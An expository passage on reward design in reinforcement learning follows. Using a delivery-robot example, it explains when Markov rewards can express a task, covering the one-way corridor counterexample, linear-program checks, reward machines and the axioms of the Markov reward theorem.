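With preference learning, the manager doesn't have to set the weights, and with generated code, she doesn't have to program. She, or somebody else, still has to make sure that the list of features is complete. If vases aren't on the list, no number of answers about preferences can give a broken vase a weight. EARS would probably include fragile objects in its first step, but it would drop them in the same step if the robot's data don't show whether a vase is intact. A feature on the list can also be wrong. In an example from Shi and Knox, the measurable variable for "minimise collisions" is peak acceleration or jerk, so the car would lose points for braking hard to avoid a crash.

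The labeller's judgement matters just as much. A labeller who watches a video would miss the dangerous force on the patient's arm in the earlier scratching task. Imagined runs avoid this problem by including the force as a number, but the labeller then has to know what 3,000 newtons would do to an arm. A language model can answer thousands of such questions cheaply, but it guesses when its instructions don't cover a trade-off. If several people answer and disagree, somebody also has to decide how to combine their preferences.

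The methods also don't remove the need to watch a trained agent. If the new robot does something odd, the manager can show the labeller that run alongside a corrected version and add the answer to the earlier ones. This works as long as some set of weights can match all the answers. Earlier, she took off 2 points for a parcel's first jolt and 10 for its second. Her answers about runs with one jolt therefore imply a penalty of 2 per jolt, while her answers about runs with two jolts imply 6. If the only feature is the number of jolts, a Bradley–Terry fit gives a penalty between 2 and 6 per jolt, which is wrong for both kinds of run, however many questions she answers.

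## Deciding whether a task can be written as a Markov reward

If the manager takes off 2 points for the first jolt and 10 for the second, no single number per jolt will match those marks. The problem isn't always this easy to see. A designer may have tried twenty sets of numbers, found that the returns still rank deliveries wrongly, and not know whether another set would work. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks no set works, and gives a procedure for checking whether one exists for a given task. The paper considers only Markov rewards, in an environment with a finite number of states and a given discount factor.

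### Three ways to state a task

The answer depends on what counts as a task. Abel and colleagues study three forms:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** A reward expresses this task if all acceptable policies have the same expected return from the start, and every other policy has a lower one.
- **An ordering of policies.** The designer ranks some policies above others and may leave the rest unranked. A reward expresses the ordering if the expected returns follow it.
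- **An ordering of runs of a fixed length.** Here the returns of the runs have to follow the ordering. The designer might rank clean deliveries within thirty moves highest, and runs that at least reach the lobby within twenty moves next.

Each policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state. A looser version of the first form lets acceptable policies have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

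If a task were just one best policy, the question would be nearly trivial, because the earlier reward of +1 for each correct action and −1 for any other always makes that policy optimal. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prefer to define a task as an ordering of policies, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best one, and the reward then has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. Abel and colleagues make a similar point about the 4×3 grid world, where "reach the good exit quickly" doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the bad exit from one that never leaves the start.

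Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three forms, there are environments with a task that no Markov reward can express. This doesn't imply that most tasks are like this. Skalse and Abate point out that Abel and colleagues give a counterexample for each form, but no general condition for determining which tasks have a Markov reward.

### One-way corridors

One small example proves the theorem for all three forms. Suppose the robot shuttles between the mail room and the office, with a north and a south corridor between them. The manager wants it to go out by one corridor and come back by the other, but she doesn't mind which it uses for which direction. The state is the room the robot is in, and the two actions, taking the north or the south corridor, both lead to the other room.

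There are four policies. NS means out by the north corridor and back by the south one, and the other names work the same way. The manager accepts NS and SN but not NN or SS. Write out(N) for the reward for going out by the north corridor, back(S) for coming back by the south one, and so on. The return of NS is then

V(NS) = out(N) + γ back(S) + γ² out(N) + … = (out(N) + γ back(S)) / (1 − γ²)

The return of every policy is likewise the sum of a part for the way out and a part for the way back. It follows that

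V(NN) + V(SS) = V(NS) + V(SN)

because each side contains all four rewards once. If NS and SN both have the highest possible return M, the right side is 2M. Neither NN nor SS can exceed M, so both of them must equal M as well. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. The looser version fails for the same reason, since two acceptable policies that each beat both unacceptable ones would make the right side larger than the left.

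For example, let the rewards be 5 for out(N), 2 for out(S), 4 for back(S) and 1 for back(N). Without discounting, a round trip earns 9 points under NS, 6 under NN or SS, and 3 under SN. The two acceptable policies, NS and SN, therefore rank first and last.

A set of acceptable policies is a policy ordering with two ranks, so the example applies to orderings of policies. It also applies to orderings of runs, because the return of a two-move run is out + γ back, a sum of the same form.

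The manager can avoid the problem by accepting only one direction. If she chooses NS, the rewards above already make it the best policy. She loses little if she needs only one working robot. But if she wants to use the reward to grade robots that other people have trained, a robot that follows SN perfectly will get the lowest mark.

Abel and colleagues give a second example, "always move in the same direction", for an agent on a grid whose state is its cell. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. If a run can start in any cell, all four can be optimal only if every direction is optimal in every cell. An agent that changes direction at every step then earns as much reward as one that never does.

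Their proofs contain a quick check for such cases. Any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in just one state. So if a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, you can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. Getting from NS to SN takes two changes and passes through NN or SS, which aren't in the set, so no reward can express this task.

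A task can pass this check and still have no reward in the strict sense. Suppose the manager objects only to SS, because the south corridor runs past a lecture hall. The set NN, NS and SN is connected, but if those three returns are equal, the equation above means SS has the same return. The looser version does have a reward. If each trip through the north corridor earns 1 point and each trip through the south corridor earns 0, a round trip earns 2 points under NN, 1 under NS or SN, and 0 under SS.

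Another kind of counterexample involves a state that the robot never reaches. Suppose the robot starts on the ground floor, and the manager wants it to stay there and to come down if it is ever upstairs. One policy does this, while another also stays on the ground floor but would remain upstairs if it were there. The robot never goes upstairs under either policy, so no reward can give them different returns.

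### A procedure that finds a reward or rules one out

Abel and colleagues turn the search for a reward into a *linear program*. In such a problem, a computer chooses numbers to make one quantity as large as possible, subject to equations and inequalities in which the unknowns are only added together or multiplied by constants. This works because, as in the theorem on hackable proxies, expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often (after discounting) the policy takes each action in each state. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure has four steps:

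1. List every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Calculate the weights for all the acceptable policies and all the listed ones.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and every listed policy to have a return at least ε lower.
4. Make ε as large as possible. If it can be above zero, the program has found a suitable reward. If it can't, no Markov reward expresses the task.

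(The rewards need limits, such as −1 and 1, because otherwise doubling them all would double ε.)

Checking only the listed policies is enough because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, the path to it from an acceptable policy would pass through a listed policy. That is impossible, because the listed policies have lower returns than the acceptable ones. So the optimal policy is acceptable. The path to it from any unacceptable policy must then also pass through a listed policy, so every unacceptable policy has a lower return than the acceptable ones.

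This saves a lot of work. With 400 states and four actions, each policy for the delivery robot has 1,200 neighbours, while the total number of policies has 241 digits.

For the corridors, the listed policies are NN and SS. Over one round trip without discounting, the requirements are

out(N) + back(S) = out(S) + back(N)

back(S) ≥ back(N) + ε

out(N) ≥ out(S) + ε

Adding the two inequalities gives out(N) + back(S) ≥ out(S) + back(N) + 2ε. The first line says that out(N) + back(S) equals out(S) + back(N), so ε can't be above zero and the program reports that no reward exists. If the manager accepts only NS, the first line no longer applies. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the program then gives +1 for each correct choice of corridor and −1 for each wrong one.

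For an ordering of policies or runs, the program needs one inequality for each comparison. Its computing time grows polynomially with the size of the environment and the length of the designer's list. The list itself can be the obstacle, since nobody could write down a complete ranking of the robot's policies. The program must also be able to use any numbers as rewards. Abel and colleagues show that if rewards are limited to a fixed set of values, such as 0 and 1, finding a reward that fits a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward problem, with a reward of 1 for "true" and 0 for "false".

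The procedure requires too much information for everyday reward design, but designers can use it to diagnose problems in a small model of the task. If it shows that no Markov reward can express the task, the designer can stop adjusting the reward values and change the form of the reward or the state.

### Random tasks

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, to see whether such failures also occur outside hand-picked examples. For each setting, they drew 200 sets of acceptable policies and ran the procedure on each. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks could not be written as a Markov reward. More tasks could be written as one under the looser condition.

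The share of tasks with a reward fell as the sets of acceptable policies grew. The most striking decline came as the policies in a set became less alike, which fits the one-change check, because very different policies have more unacceptable ones between them. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to their environments. Random sets are also a poor model of what people want. A manager who accepts two routes usually has a reason that covers both, such as their equal length, and it may be possible to write that reason as a reward.

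Abel and colleagues also used the procedure to design a reward for the 4×3 grid world, where the acceptable set consisted of two very cautious policies. An agent trained on this reward quickly learned to match one of them. An agent trained on the usual rewards of +1 and −1 at the exits ended up matching them slightly less closely. The comparison favours the designed reward, because it measures how closely an agent matches the same policies the program used to build that reward.

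### One task in several environments

A task can have a reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Suppose the robot rides a two-button lift in each of two buildings. In the first building, button 1 keeps the robot on its floor and button 2 takes it to the other floor. In the second building, the buttons are swapped. The task is to press button 1 on the ground floor and button 2 upstairs, and a run may start on either floor.

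A robot that follows these instructions always ends up on the ground floor in the first building and upstairs in the second. A reward that depends only on the floor would have to be higher for the ground floor in the first building and higher for the upper floor in the second, so no single reward of this kind works for both.

This is essentially the proof by Abel and colleagues, and it covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If the reward can also depend on the action, +1 for the correct button works in both buildings. They suspect that similar counterexamples exist for rewards of this kind, and a tie between policies provides one. Suppose chance sends the robot to either the lobby or the laboratory, and in each it can drive carefully or carelessly. The manager ranks a robot that is careless only in the lobby equal to one that is careless only in the laboratory, and ranks both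 below a robot that is always careful. On a floor where the robot goes to the lobby nine times in ten, the penalty for carelessness must be nine times as large in the laboratory as in the lobby. On a floor with the opposite proportions, it must be one ninth as large.

The designer can use the linear program to check whether a single reward works in every environment by combining the requirements from all of them. The program either returns such a reward or shows that none exists. Each added environment brings more requirements, so it may rule out rewards that worked for the others.

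### Remembering the first scrape

A Markov reward often fails because the value of an event depends on what happened earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives everyday examples. A robot should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and hasn't received it. It should earn one for serving food only if its hands are still clean from an earlier wash. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) argues that such tasks are more common than Markovian ones.

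Suppose the manager deducts 1 point for each move, 1 point for the first scrape on a delivery, because the wall has to be repainted lightly anyway, and 10 points for each later scrape. She prefers a run with one scrape to a clean run two moves longer, so a fixed penalty c per scrape would have to be below 2. She also prefers a clean run to a run with two scrapes that is five moves shorter, so 2c would have to be above 5. If all the scrapes happen against the same wall in the same cell, no reward based only on the robot's position satisfies both conditions.

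As with the jolts, the fix is to add one bit to the state that records whether the robot has already scraped a wall on this delivery. This doubles the number of states from 400 to 800.

The extra bit also lets the robot behave better. Suppose it repeatedly comes to a shortcut that saves one move but has a 0.2 chance of a scrape. The shortcut is worth taking if the penalty for a scrape is less than 5 points. With the bit, the best policy is to take the shortcut until the first scrape and the longer way after that. The robot can't switch like this if its policy depends only on its position.

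Adding memory to the state also lets a Markov reward express the corridor task. If the state includes the corridor that the robot used last, the author can give 1 point for every trip through the other one. The best runs are then exactly those with one-way traffic, in either direction. For "always move in the same direction", the state has to include the last direction, and the author can give 1 point for repeating it.

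Abel and colleagues acknowledge that rewards could depend on history, but they choose not to change the state. One of their reasons is that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with length, which makes rewards based on whole histories hard to learn from. The scrape task avoids most of this difficulty because the robot only has to remember one fact about the past.

### Reward machines

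A *reward machine* is a standard way to write down such a limited memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of memory states with two rules. One determines the next memory state from the current one and the events of the latest step, and the other determines the reward. A separate function detects the events, such as a scrape or a delivery, from what the robot does. For scrapes, the machine needs only two memory states:

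| Memory state | Event | Reward | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scrape yet | none | 0 | No scrape yet |
| No scrape yet | scrape | −1 | Scraped |
| Scraped | none | 0 | Scraped |
| Scraped | scrape | −10 | Scraped |

The usual rewards for moves and deliveries are added to these. The reward depends on history if the state is only the robot's position, but it is Markov for the pair of position and memory state, so the robot has to base its actions on both. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a reward machine as a summary of the "reward-relevant history".

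The reward machine in Toro Icarte and colleagues' example rewards an agent for delivering coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one memory state and moves to a second when the agent picks up the coffee. If the machine is in the second state when the agent reaches the office, the agent earns 1 point and the run ends. Stepping on a decoration at any time also ends the run, with no reward.

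A machine with a single memory state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can express rewards that depend on any pattern in the history that a finite memory can recognise. It can't count without limit, however. For example, a penalty of *n* points for the *n*th scrape requires a new memory state for each scrape. This limitation matters less if runs have a time limit, since 100 memory states are enough for runs of at most 100 moves.

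### What memory costs in learning

Each additional bit of memory can double the number of states the robot has to learn about. If the manager wants a separate record for each of ten doorways, the 400 states become 400 × 2¹⁰, or 409,600. A robot that learns about each state separately will have to drive past the same wall many times with different memories.

Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the extra experience this requires by showing the machine to the agent. When the robot scrapes a wall for the first time, it receives −1, but it can read from the table that it would have received −10 if it had scraped one before. It can therefore update its estimates for both memory states after a single scrape. This works because the machine changes only the reward, not the way the robot moves.

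Without the memory state, the robot receives a penalty of 1 for some scrapes and 10 for others, with nothing in the state to distinguish them. If it scrapes twice in each training run, the average penalty is 5.5, so it avoids the shortcut even when it hasn't scraped yet and should take it.

If nobody supplies the machine, the agent has to learn it from experience. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, the agent runs experiments to find out how earlier events affect the reward. But an experiment may require a particular sequence of events, which is hard to produce when the outcomes of actions depend on chance.

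Noise in the rewards makes this harder. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) give the example of a mining game in which the agent has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and take it to a market while avoiding traps. The market price varies, so two runs with the same sequence of events can earn different rewards. No ordinary reward machine can produce both. A learning algorithm that attributes the differences to earlier events may build larger and larger machines.

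In a *stochastic reward machine*, each transition has a range of possible rewards instead of a fixed one. Corazza and colleagues assume the learner is given a limit on how far a reward can lie from the average for its transition. The learner starts with an initial guess of the machine and trains on it until a run contradicts it. It first tries to correct the average rewards. If this fails, it looks for the smallest machine that fits all the contradictory runs collected so far, starting with one memory state and adding more only if needed.

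With unlimited training, the method reaches an optimal policy, provided the noise doesn't hide a real difference between rewards. This condition would fail if the penalty ranged from 8 to 10 points for the first scrape and from 8 to 12 for later ones, because the averages differ but the wider range covers the narrower one.

Corazza and colleagues tested the method on the mining game and on a farming task, with ten training runs each. A method that assumes rewards without noise ran out of time on both. A third method, which replayed each contradictory run several times to average out the noise, learned more slowly in the mining game and got stuck in the farming task, where the same sequence of events rarely occurs twice. Without noise, all three methods did equally well. A neural network given the last 200 events as input did much worse than the new method, so a long record of the past did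 not make up for failing to identify the part that matters.

### Ranking policies or outcomes

Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal by a set of policies. In their view, a goal is a preference about what happens, and the environment only limits what can happen. If the goal is a policy, an agent can achieve it by carrying out that policy, and doing so takes little intelligence.

The objection holds against the example of the robot that never goes upstairs. The robot's two policies produce the same events, so a manager who cares only about events has no reason to prefer either policy. If she does care what the robot would do upstairs, she probably expects it to be there occasionally. If some runs start upstairs, the policies produce different events, and a reward that favours the ground floor distinguishes them. The lift example has a similar weakness, because few managers care which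 button a robot presses as long as it reaches the right floor.

It doesn't resolve the corridor example. A robot that uses the same corridor in both directions produces different events from one that keeps to one-way traffic, and people in the corridor would notice. The manager can state her preference entirely in terms of runs, and the proof still holds. Bowling and colleagues accept that this case is different. They attribute it to the preference violating one of their axioms, and cite a 2022 follow-up by Abel and others that removes the counterexample by constructing a richer state. A Markov reward can therefore express the manager's goal, but only if the state records more than which room the robot is in.

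## Conditions under which preferences fit a single reward

A Markov reward exists for the jolts, the scrapes and the one-way corridors once the state records enough of the past. Bowling and colleagues identified five general conditions, or *axioms*, that determine which preferences have such a reward. A Markov reward can express the manager's preferences exactly if and only if they meet all five.

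### Preferences over histories and gambles

In their paper, a goal is a set of preferences over *histories*, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done up to some moment. Wheels slip and doors stick, so the manager also has to compare *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to histories. One lottery might be a 90% chance of a clean delivery and a 10% chance of one with a scrape. The building and the robot's policy together determine which lottery she gets.

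Her preferences over lotteries also determine how she ranks policies. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the first policy's lottery is always at least as good as the second's. A policy that has a robot charge for the first hour can therefore rank above one that has it start work immediately, provided the first policy's lottery later becomes better and stays better.

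### Four axioms about choice

Four of the axioms are older than reinforcement learning. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published them in the 1940s.

*Completeness* means that, given any two lotteries, the manager prefers one or is indifferent between them. She may be indifferent between a delivery with one scrape and a clean delivery that takes ten moves longer, but the condition fails if she can't compare them.

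*Transitivity* means her preferences don't run in a circle. Suppose she prefers a fast delivery with a scrape to a slow clean one, the slow one to a medium-paced one with a jolt, and the medium-paced one to the fast one. No scores can match these preferences, because the fast delivery would need a higher score than itself.

*Independence* requires that her preference between two options stay the same when both are given the same chance of the same other outcome. If she prefers the long route to the short one, she must still prefer it when both routes carry a one-in-four chance that a fire drill ends the run in the same way. Her choice matters only if there is no drill, and then it is the original choice.

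*Continuity* requires that if she prefers a clean delivery to parking, and parking to a broken parcel, then some gamble between the clean delivery and the broken parcel is exactly as good to her as parking. Knox and colleagues calculated this kind of indifference point for cars.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when a utility function u exists such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

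*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, shows how to construct u. The manager gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For every other outcome, she considers a gamble between those two, and the outcome's utility is the probability of the best one at which she is indifferent between the outcome and the gamble. Suppose a clean delivery is best and a broken parcel is worst, and she is indifferent between a scraped delivery and a gamble with a 95% chance of a clean delivery and a 5% chance of a broken parcel. The scraped delivery then has a utility of 0.95. If parking has a utility of 0.8, a fifty-fifty gamble between a clean delivery and parking has an expected utility of 0.9, so the axioms imply that she prefers the scraped delivery to that gamble, even though nobody has asked her to compare them.

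### A reward that depends on the whole history

These four axioms are already enough for a reward, if it may depend on everything that has happened. They guarantee a utility function u, and the earlier construction turns it into a reward for each step t after a history h:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

The manager's preferences about the jolts satisfy the four axioms, so a reward of this kind can represent them, with −2 for the first jolt and −10 for the second.

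On this reading, the reward hypothesis is true of every goal that satisfies the four axioms. But the result has little practical value, because the robot may need a complete record of the past both to work out its score and to act well.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues introduce an axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, that describes what happens to the manager's preferences when the same step is added to the start of different histories.

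The simplest case is γ = 1. Take two histories, h₁ and h₂, and a step t. A coin decides which history happens, and the manager chooses in advance which of them will have t in front of it. The axiom requires her to be indifferent:

½(t, then h₁) + ½h₂ ~ ½(t, then h₂) + ½h₁

The sign ~ means indifference. In the robot example, t is a jolt, h₁ is a delivery with one jolt, and h₂ is a clean delivery.

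| Coin | Extra jolt goes before the jolted delivery | Extra jolt goes before the clean delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | two jolts: −12 | one jolt: −2 |
| Tails | no jolts: 0 | one jolt: −2 |
| Average | −6 | −2 |

She prefers the second arrangement, so her preferences violate the axiom and no plain sum of rewards can express them. If she subtracted 2 points for every jolt, both averages would be −2 and the axiom would hold.

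The coin is a way of comparing the sizes of two preferences without assuming any numbers. In terms of utility, the indifference means that

u(t, then h₁) − u(t, then h₂) = u(h₁) − u(h₂)

so a step in front leaves the difference between the two histories unchanged. In the general version, the step multiplies the difference by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which may vary from step to step. The fair coin then becomes a weighted one, with probabilities 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ), where γ is short for γ(t):

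1/(1 + γ) (t, then h₁) + γ/(1 + γ) h₂ ~ 1/(1 + γ) (t, then h₂) + γ/(1 + γ) h₁

No single factor works for the manager's jolts. An extra jolt increases the difference between a jolted and a clean delivery from 2 to 10, which requires a factor of 5, but it doesn't change the difference between two clean deliveries of unequal length, which requires a factor of 1. The one-way corridors also break the axiom, because the better way back depends on the way out, and no factor in this range can reverse a preference.

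### From the axioms to a Markov reward

The rest of the proof is short. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. Now put the empty history in place of h₂ in the general version and multiply through by 1 + γ. The result is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

By the *Markov reward theorem*, preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they have a utility function of this form, in which r and γ depend only on the step. The reward is unique except for its unit.

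The preferences also determine what kind of return the agent should maximise. If γ(t) is always 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. If γ(t) is a constant below 1, it is the ordinary discounted return. A factor of 0 ends the run, because nothing after that step counts. The factors can also vary within a run. If an ordinary move has a factor of 0.99 and a lift ride takes as long as ten moves, the ride's factor should be 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

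### Why one fixed discount is too narrow

Most reinforcement learning software uses a single discount factor for all steps. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example in which no single discount factor works. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The agent can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up.

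Pitis also assigns utilities to four plans that include jumps. With γ = 0.9, a reward that matches those plans and the low path gives the middle path −20 and the high path −30. The middle path therefore ranks above the high one, the reverse of the intended order. Pitis proves that the same happens with every fixed γ below 1.

The following values for the plans with jumps reproduce these figures:

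| Plan | Intended utility | One discount (γ = 0.9) | A discount for each path |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the middle path, jump down now | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Wait one step, then jump | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| From the high path, jump down twice, starting now | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Wait one step, then do the same | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 | −30 | 50 |

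With γ = 0.9, the reward r for waiting on the middle path must satisfy r + 0.9 × 80 = 70, so r is −2. Waiting forever then returns −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. On the high path, the same calculation gives −3 per step and −30 in total. If each path can have its own discount, a step on the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and a step on the high path a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. These values fit every line of the table.

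Pitis assumes that the agent's preferences are rational, meaning that they satisfy the four older axioms and three new ones. Under the new axioms, two policies must be equally good if they produce the same behaviour, the ranking of plans must stay the same before and after an action, and what happens in the very distant future must matter less and less. From all seven axioms, Pitis derives a utility with the same structure as the one in the Markov reward theorem, in which the discount depends on the state and the action.

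Pitis's discount can also exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. Bowling and colleagues assume that the discount never exceeds 1. Older proofs of that limit consider what would happen if the agent repeated one step forever. Pitis objects that many steps can't be repeated, and that it makes no sense to ask a chess program to evaluate the same pawn move over and over.

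A single discount is enough if the agent only has to find the best policy. For any fixed γ below 1, Pitis proves that some reward has the same optimal policy as the true preferences and gives that policy the same value. The third column of the cliff example uses this reward. An agent that maximises it jumps down to the low path at once, as it should. But the reward misranks the other paths, so an agent that has not discovered the low path will choose the middle path, worth 0, over the high one, worth 50.

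### When rewards simply add up

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh worked out which extra condition gives a plain sum of rewards. They start from *memorylessness*, the condition that the past never changes which of two futures is better. Together with the four older axioms, memorylessness gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their own fifth axiom without the upper limit of 1 on the multiplier.

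Under memorylessness, whether a step is worthwhile can depend on what comes after it. Suppose crushing the parcel loses 10 points and makes all later points count for a tenth as much, because nobody is waiting for a crushed parcel. If the rest of the run would lose 30 points, the robot does better by crushing the parcel, since −10 − 3 = −13 is better than −30. If the rest would gain 15 points, crushing the parcel gives −10 + 1.5 = −8.5, so the robot avoids crushing it.

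The stronger condition, *additivity*, excludes this. Every multiplier is then 1, so crushing the parcel carries the same penalty whatever follows. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* describes the axiom as hard to interpret and suggests looking at one of its consequences: if some parts of a run are already fixed, the agent can ignore them and optimise each of the others separately. If this isn't true of a designer's task, a plain sum of rewards can't represent her preferences. Additivity may fail even if it is true, because the consequence is weaker than the axiom.

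A third condition is that only the start and end of a run matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics, where judges mark the whole performance. The utility of a run is then φ(final state) − φ(first state), for some function φ. This is the undiscounted form of potential-based shaping, with φ as the potential. If a manager cares only about where the parcel ends up, φ can specify the whole task.

### Whether a goal has to satisfy the axioms

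The fifth axiom differs from the other four because someone can violate it without being confused. A manager who minds the second jolt more than the first violates it, but her preferences satisfy it once the state records earlier jolts. Bowling and colleagues also allow a designer who observes more than the agent does to keep that record.

Theorists can also build the memory into the preferences. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences depend on a record updated after each choice and each new state. It keeps a consistency condition: if one plan's continuation is at least as good as another's in every possible next state, then the first plan is at least as good now.

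A more detailed record can sometimes resolve an apparent violation of the older axioms as well. The manager's preferences might no longer look circular once the record shows which parcels were urgent. But if she really does prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent her preferences, however much detail is added.

Psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have shown that people's choices often break the older axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from pursuing it. The theorem is about the goal, which a person could state consistently even if her choices are inconsistent.

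This defends the theorem, but a designer has to work out what the goal is, mainly from what people choose. Bowling and colleagues mention someone who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when day 100 arrives. No Markov reward of the kind in the theorem leads to both choices, since the hundred days of waiting can shrink the difference between the two options but can't reverse it. The designer has to decide which choice reflects the goal and which is a lapse, and she can't tell from the axioms.

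### Values that resist comparison

A further objection to completeness is that someone who reasons perfectly might still be unable to compare two things. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, and it questions completeness in particular. Happiness and justice may not be comparable, and it is hard to say what common unit could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. The paper quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as mass or length. David Abel, who co-wrote the paper, also helped prove the Markov reward theorem.

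The objection combines two ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls values incommensurable if they have no common numerical scale, and calls two things incomparable if no relation such as "better than" holds between them. The axioms do not assume a common scale. The manager only has to choose between lotteries, and the scale is derived from her choices. So a scale can be derived even if nobody knows in advance how many minutes a person's privacy is worth. But if she really can't compare two outcomes, completeness fails and no scale can be derived.

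A small improvement to one option can distinguish an inability to compare two options from indifference between them. Suppose the robot can deliver faster with its camera on, but the camera films everyone in the corridor, and the manager thinks neither option is better. If she were indifferent, making the filmed delivery one minute faster would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she wasn't indifferent.

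Chang (1997) argued in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* that no bearers of value are incomparable, and that there are more ways of comparing things than people usually suppose. According to Henrik Andersson's summary on PhilPapers, she adds a fourth relation, *parity*, to "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". The filmed and unfilmed deliveries might be on a par. The case against completeness holds if either incomparability or parity exists, because the axiom recognises only the three usual relations.

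The robot still has to choose one option, and a designer could reasonably let it choose either. But a single reward fixes exactly how many seconds gained would make up for being filmed, and one second more always decides the matter. The robot could instead keep several utility functions, treat an option as better only when all of them agree, and ask the manager when they don't. This is close to planning with several candidate rewards, except that the candidates are no longer guesses at one true reward. Completeness does little harm if the robot only has to weigh moves against scrapes, which the manager can compare with a little thought.

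*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends that researchers know which goals the axioms exclude and consider other ways of stating goals, but it doesn't advise them to give up rewards. The older axioms also exclude some goals, because hard limits and strict priorities can violate independence or continuity.

### Reward as a notation

*The syntax and semantics of goals*, by David Abel and Mark Ho, compares rewards with sentences. A sentence has a form (its syntax) and a meaning (its semantics). Rewards are the form of a goal, and preferences are its meaning. A single reward, such as 7 or the −6 for hitting a wall, has no meaning on its own. It gets its meaning only through the choices it leads to, together with the other rewards and the rule for adding them up.

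Two different reward tables can therefore mean the same thing, just as an active sentence and its passive version can. For example, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the meaning, and neither does potential-based shaping. Abel and Ho add that one equivalent version can be more useful than another. Someone who wants to eat out less may find it easier to plan to cook at home more, because it is simpler to think of one dish than of all the restaurants to avoid.

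On this view, the theorem describes what one notation, the Markov reward, can express. Markov rewards are popular largely because they are easy to compute with. The agent can work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow, without considering whole runs. Abel and Ho list other notations that can express more, including formulas about the order of events and programs that compute rewards, but note that some are harder to compute with.

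These conditions do not settle whether a designer should start with rewards or with preferences. Starting with preferences makes it clear what the rewards have to achieve, but someone then has to state the preferences.

### Getting the preferences and computing the reward

The theorem guarantees a reward for preferences that already exist in full. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs it. The manager ranks every possible step, along with every step performed twice in a row. For each one she then finds the break-even gamble between the best and the worst, which gives its utility. The utility of a single step is its reward. Its discount follows from the utility of the repeated step:

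γ(t) = u(t, then t)/r(t) − 1

If one jolt has a utility of −2 and two have −3.8, the discount is 0.9. (The formula doesn't work for a step with a reward of 0, which needs a different step after it.)

The algorithm is efficient for a computer, but it requires the manager to answer tens of thousands of questions. With 400 states and four actions, the robot has 1,600 possible steps, so she has about 3,200 items to rank. Sorting them takes more than 30,000 comparisons. If she needs seven questions to find each break-even probability to within 1%, that adds another 22,000. Many of the items are also impossible, such as delivering the same parcel twice in succession, and it isn't clear what a preference about them would mean.

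The algorithm also doesn't check the axioms. For the manager's actual marks, −2 and −12, it would give a discount of 5, which is out of range and would at least alert her to a problem. But suppose she takes off 2 points for the first jolt, 1.8 for the second and 50 for the third. The algorithm would return a discount of 0.9, which looks normal, because it doesn't use her mark for three jolts.

Pitis describes a problem with judging recorded runs. Suppose the robot races past an open stairwell and doesn't fall. The manager could score the run for the fast delivery that happened or for the fall that might have happened. Expected utility already accounts for the danger through the runs in which the robot does fall, so if she also deducts points from the lucky run, she counts the same risk twice. Pitis avoids the ambiguity by asking for preferences over whole policies from a given starting state,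 but concedes that there is no obvious way to get people to express these.

Even if a reward function is correct on paper, someone has to compute the reward at every step. A designer's preferences can depend on things the robot doesn't observe, such as a scrape on a wall behind it. If the robot has no sensor for scrapes, either the manager installs one or somebody inspects the walls and sends the robot the reward.

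## Limits, priorities, risk and several people's interests

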